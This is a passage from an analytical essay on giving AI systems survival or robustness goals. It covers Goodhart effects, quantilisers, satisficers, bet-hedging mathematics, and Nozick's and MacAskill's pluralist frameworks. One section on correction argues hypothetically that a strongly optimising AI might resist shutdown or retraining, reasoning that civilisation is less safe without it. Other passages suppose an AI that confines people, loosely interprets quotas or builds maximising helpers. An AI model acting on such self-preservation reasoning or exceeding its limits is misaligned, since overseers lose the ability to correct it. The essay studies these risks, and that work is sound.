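This example uses invented figures to show how the Goodhart effect works when the goal is survival. Each row adds one measure to those above it. Overall value is one point for each percentage point of survival, plus whatever else people gain and minus whatever else they lose.

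| Measure added | Chance of surviving the century | Change in overall value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0 |
| Vaccine stocks | 97% | +2.5 |
| Asteroid defence | 97.5% | +3.0 |
| Inspection of dangerous laboratories | 98% | +3.3 |
| Constant surveillance of everyone | 98.1% | +0.4 |
| Confinement in shelters | 98.2% | −19.5 |

Survival is a good guide to overall value for the first three measures. After that, the easy ways to make people safer have run out, and the remaining ones sacrifice a great deal that the goal leaves out. An AI whose goal is only the middle column will go on to the last row. Someone who knew the right-hand column could stop it in time, but they could also have made that column its goal.

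Maier and colleagues argue that developers face this problem with any general-purpose AI. Developers can't state exactly what they want, training never gives the AI exactly the goal they state, and nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimisation will start to do harm. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on how strongly they optimise such systems.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines the more extreme hypothesis that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity", without taking a position on whether it is true. The argument it analyses begins with the difficulty of defining concepts such as "humans" and "being alive", which affects even the goal of human survival. An AI given that goal and a slightly faulty definition might preserve frozen embryos, or bodies that never wake, and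 count humanity as safe.

All such arguments assume that people have one definite set of true values, which a proxy can fail to match. *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* questions whether they do. If they don't, it is harder to say exactly when optimisation goes wrong. Survival is still a bad goal to give an AI, though, because it could lead the AI to confine everyone to shelters, which is a bad outcome on almost any account of what people value.

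### How much optimisation does the damage

The Goodhart objection is closely related to the idea that value is fragile. Yudkowsky argued that a future steered by values even slightly different from human ones might contain almost nothing worth having. Carlsmith thinks that, for fairly similar goals, this depends a good deal on extreme optimisation. Someone who wants to raise average happiness and someone who wants to raise total happiness would both pay for a malaria clinic if they pursued their goals mildly. If they pursued them to the extreme with unlimited power, one might create a small population of blissful people and the other an enormous population whose lives are barely good.

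Mild optimisation is enough to cause trouble when an AI's goal has little in common with human values. An AI that mildly pursued making paperclips would produce almost nothing that people want. Survival is much closer to human values, so an AI that pursued it mildly would probably do things that most people welcome, such as stocking vaccines. Carlsmith leaves open how much optimisation it takes before similar goals lead to very different outcomes, and notes that people with powerful AI might optimise as intensely as the AI itself.

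Pluralists might hope that several AI systems with slightly wrong goals would do less damage than one. Carlsmith finds this intuition common but doesn't see a strong argument for it. If each system filled its share of the universe with a different office supply, people would be no better off than if one system filled it all with paperclips.

Researchers have looked for ways to make an AI optimise less. *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* uses "robustness" to mean tolerance of errors, including errors in the goal, and discusses one such method, the quantiliser. A quantiliser picks at random from the best-scoring share of the actions that some safe source, such as a person, might have taken, rather than taking the action with the highest score. If that source would choose a disastrous action one time in a million, a quantiliser that picks from the top 1 per cent will choose it at most one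 time in 10,000.

This guarantee holds even if the score is badly wrong. But the risk builds up over repeated decisions, to as much as 1 per cent after a hundred. *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* adds that nobody knows how large a share is safe, and that a quantiliser might solve its problem by building an AI that does maximise.

### Survival as a side condition

A more modest option is to make robustness a condition that an AI must satisfy while pursuing something else. The AI maximises some other value V(π) subject to P(civilisation survives) ≥ β. De Lara and colleagues similarly say that a planner can use a separate criterion to choose among the paths that respect the limits. Once the chance of survival reaches β, the AI has no reason to give up any more of V for safety.

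In the example above, a β of 98 per cent gives the best result, because the AI can stop after inspecting laboratories. Raising β by only 0.1 percentage points, to 98.1 per cent, requires constant surveillance, which cancels most of what the first three measures gained. At 99 per cent no plan qualifies, and the AI needs some other instruction. If it is told to get as close to β as possible, it will confine everyone after all. Whoever sets β is deciding how much freedom people should give up for safety, so the condition involves the same dispute about values as the goal did.

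The condition also places no restriction on V. Tekofsky defended the five goals by saying that an AI with the goal of making paperclips would still have to avoid damaging humanity's survival. That treats the five goals as limits on the AI, although elsewhere in the exchange they are things for it to optimise. Such limits can prevent extinction if their definitions are sound, but they don't correct a bad goal. The AI could still keep 10,000 healthy people on a reserve and turn the rest of the world into paperclips.

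### Robustness until people know better

Another defence treats robustness as a provisional aim. People don't yet agree on what they want from the future, so an AI could keep civilisation going while they work it out. The function to preserve would then be people's ability to change course, through institutions such as elections, courts and a free press, and through the power to retrain the AI or switch it off.

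This is the best answer to the objection about tyranny, because a tyranny that nobody can remove fails the test however stable it is. It also fits De Lara's framework, in which acceptable paths can be required to meet conditions over a whole period, such as a free election at least once every five years. A constraint on each day's conditions could express that only if those conditions included the time since the last election.

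But correction needs a procedure, and somebody has to choose it. The United States held regular elections before the Civil War, yet enslaved people had no vote on slavery. An AI that protected those elections would have protected a correction procedure that excluded the people slavery harmed most. It would also need a rule for when voters want to abolish elections. Stopping them would overrule the people it is supposed to serve, but letting them go ahead may leave nobody able to correct later mistakes. Any rule will entrench something, though a commitment to let all adults vote and argue entrenches much less than a full theory of the good life does.

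This aim could also go wrong if an AI optimised for it too strongly. Damming a river and settling a new continent both close off some possibilities, so an AI that kept as many options open as it could might forbid people to do anything irreversible. The aim would have to protect a short list of ways to correct mistakes, and otherwise let people make choices they can't undo.

The hardest part of giving an AI this goal is keeping the AI itself open to correction. Maier and colleagues argue that strong optimisation favours systems that resist control, because a system that is switched off or restricted usually achieves less of its goal. An AI meant to protect civilisation has an especially persuasive reason to resist, since it may calculate that civilisation is less safe without it. The provisional aim therefore works only if the AI accepts correction even when it expects the correction to make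 civilisation less robust. That requirement can't follow from the goal of robustness, so developers would have to build it in separately.

People could also pursue robustness themselves instead of giving it to an AI as a goal. Adaptive Agents' *Beyond Alignment* recommends making society robust to AI rather than trying to give AI a perfect set of values. It proposes stress tests, continuous monitoring, circuit breakers that can shut a system down, and regulation based on outcomes, much as regulators test new medicines and withdraw those that turn out to be harmful. People could then revise what they mean by robustness as they go along. But this approach depends on mistakes being survivable, because regulators would withdraw some systems only after they had caused harm, and they couldn't withdraw an AI that had already learned to prevent its own removal.

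## Whether aiming at robustness ends in one optimised outcome

Any goal that ranks possible futures puts one future at the top, or several that tie. Pluralists may therefore fear that an AI with the goal of making civilisation robust would bring back the single optimised outcome they wanted to avoid. That fear could be about four different things, because "one outcome" can mean:

- one design, so that every system is alike
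- one fixed end state, so that the arrangement stops changing, however varied it is inside
- one decision-maker, who chooses the arrangement for everyone
- one standard of value, which ranks every arrangement by a single measure

A zoo keeps hundreds of species under one management. Natural selection has produced millions of species by roughly one standard, reproductive success, but nobody directs it and it has never reached an end state. An AI's goal could likewise avoid one kind of single outcome and still lead to another.

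### A best arrangement that is a mixture

Some plants leave part of their seed dormant each year. Fewer seeds sprout in an average year, but one drought can't kill all the offspring. Biologists call this bet-hedging, which *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* defines as a strategy that lowers average success within a generation but raises growth across many generations. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) traces the mathematics to John Kelly, who applied information theory to betting on horse races in 1956.

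Suppose a plant can produce three kinds of seed. Half of all years are wet, 30 per cent are dry and 20 per cent are frosty, in random order. Each kind of seed triples in one sort of year and dies out in the other two. The plant produces the three kinds in the same proportions every year.

| Seed for wet, dry and frosty years | Average growth a year | Long-run growth a year | Change in the worst year |
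|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 50% | Extinction | −100% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 14% | 7% | −40% |
| A third of each | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Producing only wet-year seed maximises the expected size of the population. But the population then survives ten years only if all ten are wet, which happens about one time in a thousand. In that case it grows 59,049-fold, which raises the average over all cases to 58-fold. Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, give a similar example of a gambler who always backs the horse with the highest expected return and almost surely goes bankrupt.

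Growth compounds, so a population that loses half its members has to double to recover. The long-run rate therefore depends on the average logarithm of growth. If the three kinds of seed have shares b₁, b₂ and b₃, and their years have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, this average is

G = p₁ ln(3b₁) + p₂ ln(3b₂) + p₃ ln(3b₃).

G has a single peak, where each share equals the corresponding probability. This is Kelly's rule, and here it gives shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The population then grows by 50 per cent in a wet year, shrinks by 10 per cent in a dry one and shrinks by 40 per cent in a frosty one, so its long-run growth is about 7 per cent a year. A single standard of value can therefore have exactly one best answer that requires three designs.

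The mixture doesn't need a decision-maker either. Rivoire and Leibler contrast an investor, who centralises information and decisions, with a biological population, in which nobody does. If several lineages mix seed types in different proportions, the one that follows Kelly's rule almost surely outgrows the others. After a century, that lineage will typically be about a thousand times as large as one that started at the same size and produced the types in equal thirds. Selection therefore removes the variety between lineages, until every plant hedges in the same way by producing the winning lineage's mix of seed.

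Rivoire and Leibler's model also gives a reason to let individuals judge for themselves. Suppose there are two kinds of year, equally common, and two kinds of seed, each of which triples in its own kind of year. If the whole population relies on one forecast that is right 90 per cent of the time, it does best when 90 per cent of its seed suits the forecast year and 10 per cent suits the other, and it typically grows by 117 per cent a year. If each seed instead reads its own signal, with the same accuracy and independent errors, 90 per cent of the seed suits the year every time and the population grows by 170 per cent. A planner who could collect all those signals in time would do better still, because the majority would almost always be right, but one who replaced them with a single forecast, no more accurate than each signal, would do worse than the seeds do on their own.

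### What the best mixture leaves out

A fourth kind of seed might double in wet years and die in the others. The best mixture would contain none of it, because it fails in the same years as the ordinary wet-year seed and grows less in wet years. Moving 10 per cent of the population from the ordinary wet-year seed to this one would halve long-run growth, from 7 to 3.5 per cent. Rivoire and Leibler make the general point that the best strategy never uses a type that does worse than another in every environment.

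An AI that maximised robustness would treat ways of life in the same manner. A monastic order may be exposed to the same crises as its neighbours and produce less than they do. If the order adds no protection, the AI has no reason to give it any land, however much the monks value their way of life.

A good enough generalist can also displace designs that did add protection to the mixture. Suppose a new kind of seed grows by 10 per cent a year whatever the weather. The best mixture is then 75 per cent generalist, 22.5 per cent wet-year seed and 2.5 per cent dry-year seed, with no frost seed. A generalist that grew by 50 per cent every year would replace all the others. Perfect forecasts would have a similar effect, since everyone could then adopt the design that suits the coming year. An optimiser therefore keeps several designs only while each has some weakness and the future is uncertain.

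Choosing the best mixture also depends on knowing the odds. If wet, dry and frosty years are in fact equally common, a population that sticks to 50, 30 and 20 per cent shrinks by about 7 per cent a year. According to *Playing it safe* (2023), the growth lost by assuming the wrong odds equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the assumed probabilities are from the true ones. Like Carlson and Doyle's forest, the mixture is tuned to expected conditions, and all three kinds might die in a fourth sort of year that nobody had expected.

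There is also no single best mixture for robustness in general, because the best mixture depends on the period and the measure the planner chooses. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito, 2025) reports simulations of populations of 100 individuals that could divide their offspring between two habitats. In one habitat, the population grew by 20 per cent in two years out of three and shrank by 30 per cent in the third. In the other, it shrank by 2 per cent every year. Dividing the offspring gave the best long-term chance of survival, but the best division depended on how many generations the researchers counted. In the seed example, a planner who cared only about never losing ground would choose equal thirds and give up all growth.

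The biological evidence is weaker than the mathematical argument. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) notes that clear cases of bet-hedging in the wild remain hard to identify, and that Kelly's rule assumes an infinite horizon. The rule shows that optimising need not produce uniformity, but it does not guarantee that the surviving variety is the kind people care about.

### Variety for its own sake

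If diversity is valuable only as insurance against shocks, an optimiser will keep only as much as that insurance requires. In *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that variety is also valuable in itself, so a more varied world can be better even if the variety serves no further purpose.

MacAskill compares two worlds with equally many people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and no two lives are much alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. Most people prefer Variety, but two widely accepted principles together imply that Homogeneity is better. The first is that raising everyone in Variety to the level of the best-off person makes the world better, since nobody loses. The second is that only levels of welfare count, so replacing these people with copies at the same level makes the world neither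 better nor worse. The choice could become practical if people learn to create digital minds, because anyone could then copy the most efficient happy mind as often as resources allowed.

Variety helps people learn, and it is a sensible hedge for anyone unsure what is valuable. MacAskill accepts both points but thinks they don't fully explain the preference for Variety. Offered an immensely long life, most people would choose many wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if repetition never bored them. Achieving something for the first time, such as reaching the South Pole, also seems worth more than achieving it for the thousandth. The analogy with a single life is imperfect, because someone who relives one experience misses all the others, whereas nobody lives through all the lives in a world. Still, the analogy makes it hard to dismiss the preference as merely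 a hedge.

On the saturation view, a life adds less value the more lives like it already exist, and there is an upper limit to the value any one kind of life can contribute. Suppose resources allow either 100 copies of a life with a welfare of 11, or ten lives of each of ten very different kinds with a welfare of 10. Total welfare is 1,100 for the copies and 1,000 for the mixture. But if each kind contributes a value of w/(w + 100), where w is its total welfare, the copies are worth 0.92 and the mixture is worth 5.

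This rule protects the monks if their life is unlike any other, even if they add nothing to robustness. But it is still a single standard of value, and an AI that maximised it would look for one best distribution of lives. If people freely chose to live alike, the AI would count that as a loss and might try to prevent it. The rule also requires somebody to decide how alike two lives are, and MacAskill says that the structure for comparing them is, for now, a piece of mathematics chosen to give the desired results.

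Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that such a theory repeats the original mistake of assuming that a theorist can derive the best future. It argues that people find out what is worth wanting by living in different ways, and that the variety that matters is a by-product of their freedom to do so. That is a good reason not to give an AI the goal of increasing a measure of variety. But if variety matters only because it leads to discovery, the case for it weakens as people learn more, and a community that taught the rest of the world nothing new would have no claim to protection. The monks are safer if the rules protect their freedom to live as they do, because that protection doesn't depend on calculating their value or on their discovering anything.

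### Thresholds and quotas

An optimiser drops the fourth kind of seed to get the highest possible growth. But if the population only has to meet the threshold of not shrinking in the long run, up to about a fifth of it can be the fourth kind. In the same way, a society that is robust enough can support ways of life that add nothing to its robustness.

That room disappears if someone optimises the choices the threshold leaves open. Once survival is likely enough, an AI that maximises some other value will again look for a single best plan. To keep that room, people have to make those choices themselves, for different and sometimes conflicting reasons.

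A legislature or a treaty could set the threshold, and a regulator could enforce it. Bank regulators do roughly this when they require a minimum of capital and let each bank choose its own loans. But banks can all meet the minimum and still buy the same assets. Competition may also push them all down to the minimum, which leaves no reserve if the regulator has set it too low.

A quota makes diversity itself a constraint. Requiring 5 per cent of the seed to be of the fourth kind would reduce long-run growth from 7.1 to 5.3 per cent. An optimiser will therefore supply exactly 5 per cent, in whichever form satisfies the quota with the least loss of growth. If the quota defines "different" badly, that may be a trivial variation on the first design. An AI with the quota written into its goal gains nothing by breaking it but can gain by interpreting it loosely, so someone other than the AI should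 judge compliance.

Quotas for people raise a further difficulty, because a rule that 5 per cent of the population must be monks would keep some of them in the monastery against their will. It would be safer to reserve resources for new or unpopular ways of life and let people decide whether to use them. The largest users of resources would gain most from taking this reserve, so an authority with power over them would have to protect it.

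### Satisficers and quantilisers

A different approach is to make the AI a satisficer, which accepts any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Its designers decide what is good enough, but the AI enforces that limit on itself, so the approach works only if the AI remains a satisficer.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that an agent seeking only a good-enough outcome (a satisficer) may have reason to become one that seeks the best outcome (a maximiser). In one example, a game-show contestant wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down for 10. As a satisficer she would have to accept the 9, so before the toss her expected prize is only 8.5. She can meet her target only if she first stops being a satisficer. As a maximiser she would hold out for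 10, which raises her expected prize to 9.

The example depends on an ambitious target, since a contestant who wanted 8 would have no reason to change. But *Agents that don't become maximisers* points to a more general weakness, which is that if any plan meets the target, the plan with the highest expected score does too. A satisficer's rule allows it to choose that plan, though it doesn't have to. One reader of Armstrong's post added that an easy way to reach a target is often to build a helper that gathers as many resources as it can, and the helper may continue after the satisficer has reached its target. For example, an AI that needed only a 98 per cent chance of survival might build a defence system that then confined everyone to gain another tenth of a per cent.

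An upper limit would help, and it should apply to the means the AI uses, such as how much energy it consumes or how many people it monitors. It also has to cover everything the AI builds. It shouldn't apply to survival itself, because nobody wants an AI to make civilisation less safe once safety passes a set level. People outside the AI could check some of these limits, which makes them easier to enforce than a rule about how the AI thinks. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* goes further and explores agents that have aspirations to meet but no objective function to maximise.

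Quantilisers, which pick at random from the better actions that some safe source might have taken, have a different weakness, which is that they can repeat the source's common mistakes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Jessica Taylor's work on them, gives the example of a maximiser that tries to earn money on the stock market without caring whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser that imitated human traders would seldom choose a plan that caused one, provided such plans were rare among the traders' own. According to *When to use quantilization*, people can forget to penalise some mistakes in the score, as long as they don't often make those mistakes themselves.

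An AI trading in markets could imitate millions of past trades, but no one has a record of safely run world orders. If the AI sampled from the plans of past rulers, many of those plans would involve conquest and persecution. How to train a quantiliser is also an open question, according to a participant in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter.

Randomness also doesn't guarantee diversity. If one quantiliser chooses for the whole world, everyone lives under the plan it happens to draw. If a thousand towns each use a separate quantiliser, the results will vary, but only as much as the safe source does. Diversity therefore depends more on the number of separate decisions than on whether each one falls slightly short of the optimum.

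### A framework for many utopias

A framework restricts how people may treat one another and lets them decide the rest. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed the best-known one in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People may form any kind of community and leave it when they like, but no community may force its way of life on outsiders. The framework is libertarian, but as the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains, a community within it could abolish private property or organise itself around one religion.

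Nozick didn't believe that one society could be best for everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick's framework is a discovery procedure, in which communities compete for members and people learn what suits them by trying different communities. It may therefore provide a better filter than survival, since a community would grow by attracting people instead of conquering them. But the framework doesn't ensure that people choose variety. Nozick noted that only about 6 per cent of Israeli adults chose to live on a kibbutz when they were free to live there or elsewhere.

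The framework needs an enforcer because some people, whom Nozick calls imperialistic utopians, would force everyone into one pattern. Nozick treats the framework as roughly equivalent to a minimal state, which protects people against violence, theft and fraud, but he also says that it might have no central authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that peaceful communities could discover for themselves how to cooperate against the imperialists. Several communities would then share enforcement, but this would work only while their combined strength exceeded that of the imperialists.

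An obvious objection is that Nozick's framework is itself a single outcome. Mark Friedman's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* summarises a version of this objection by the political theorist Chandran Kukathas. Kukathas argues that a state is never merely a framework, because it offers its own way of life and can defend it by force. Its taxes may destroy communities that produce little surplus, and the state must decide how easy it is to leave. Friedman replies that Nozick was defending an ideal state, not any actual one, and that existing anarchies are violent.

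The reply may rescue Nozick's theory, but it doesn't help anyone who has to build a framework. A community might teach its children only a language that no outsider speaks. If the framework ignores this, the children's right to leave is of little use to them, but requiring schools to teach a second language would change the community. Neither policy is neutral, so the framework does impose a standard of value. But that standard settles far less than a plan for the whole of society would. It permits many designs, lets them change, and can work without a central planner, so it is a single outcome in only one of the four senses.

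### How a framework can fail

In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) asks what would happen to such a framework after advanced AI arrives. The answer depends on how well each culture maintains itself and how easily people and ideas move between cultures.

| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures that maintain themselves | Sealed enclaves that nobody can leave | Many cultures that people can join, leave and learn from |
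| Cultures that lose their identity | Permanent stagnation | One culture takes over |

Only the top right-hand corner of the scheme is what Nozick wanted. Openness lets people escape a bad community, but it also lets the most infectious culture spread everywhere. A community could respond by using AI to screen every message from outside, and end up as a prison. The scheme describes extremes and gives no estimate of how likely each is. But a world of sealed enclaves might be extremely diverse and still have lost the ability to correct any of its mistakes, and counting cultures would miss that danger.

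### Viatopia

MacAskill's proposal is more openly temporary. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as a stage at which society is heading for a "near-best" future, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. MacAskill compares it to travellers who don't know where to go and climb to higher ground to see more. Utopians choose a destination in advance, while piecemeal reformers solve the most urgent problem without choosing one.

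A viatopia would have things that are useful for almost any aim, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures possible and help people reflect on their values. Robustness is therefore one part of the goal, wanted so that people can choose among those futures later. Aiming for viatopia resembles the provisional aim of keeping civilisation going until people know better, but it requires more, because a society could be safe and free to change course and still reason badly about where to go.

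MacAskill offers the list as an illustration and leaves a concrete description for later essays, so it isn't yet clear who would enforce the arrangement. The list includes both keeping options open and making the viatopian structures stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. These aims are in tension, because the more stable the structures are, the more they look like a fixed end state.

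Leaving the waystation would be difficult too. If people must agree on the best future before they move on, they may never leave. But a single body with the power to declare the reflection over would make the most important decision on everyone's behalf. Both dangers are smaller if communities can settle on different futures at different times while the rules that keep them from harming one another remain in force.

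The idea of a "near-best" future also assumes that some standard can rank futures, even if nobody knows it yet. Leibo and colleagues don't make that assumption. They point out that people often obey rules they dislike, because they accept the procedure, benefit from the system, follow habit or are forced to, as when the American federal government enforced school desegregation. A framework can therefore hold without shared values. But the desegregation example shows that a framework may have to overrule a local way of life, and somebody must judge when that is justified.

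### Four separate conditions

Since the four kinds of single outcome have different causes, preventing one doesn't prevent the others.

| Single outcome | Conditions for avoiding it |
|---|---|
| One design | No generalist does well enough under every shock to replace the rest, and the rules leave room for ways of life that add no protection |
| One fixed end state | People can still change the rules, and enough alternatives remain in working order to change to |
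| One decision-maker | Several independent bodies enforce the limits and can together overrule any one of them, including the AI |
| One standard of value | The shared rules cover only a few serious harms, and nobody ranks the arrangements that comply with them |

An AI could run a thousand different societies according to its own plan and meet only the first condition. In a world that met only the third, people everywhere might still copy one successful design. The last condition is a matter of degree, because even the choice of which harms to forbid depends on values.

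The conditions can also conflict, because the right to leave raises the same problem as a vote to abolish elections. If a majority can remove the right, nobody can escape that decision by moving away. If nobody can change it, the people who first wrote it have decided for all later generations. Constitutions usually deal with this by making some rules harder to amend than others. A framework could do the same by requiring, for example, that most communities approve any change to the right to leave in two votes a generation apart. Change would still be possible, but a bad proposal would have to win over a second generation of voters.
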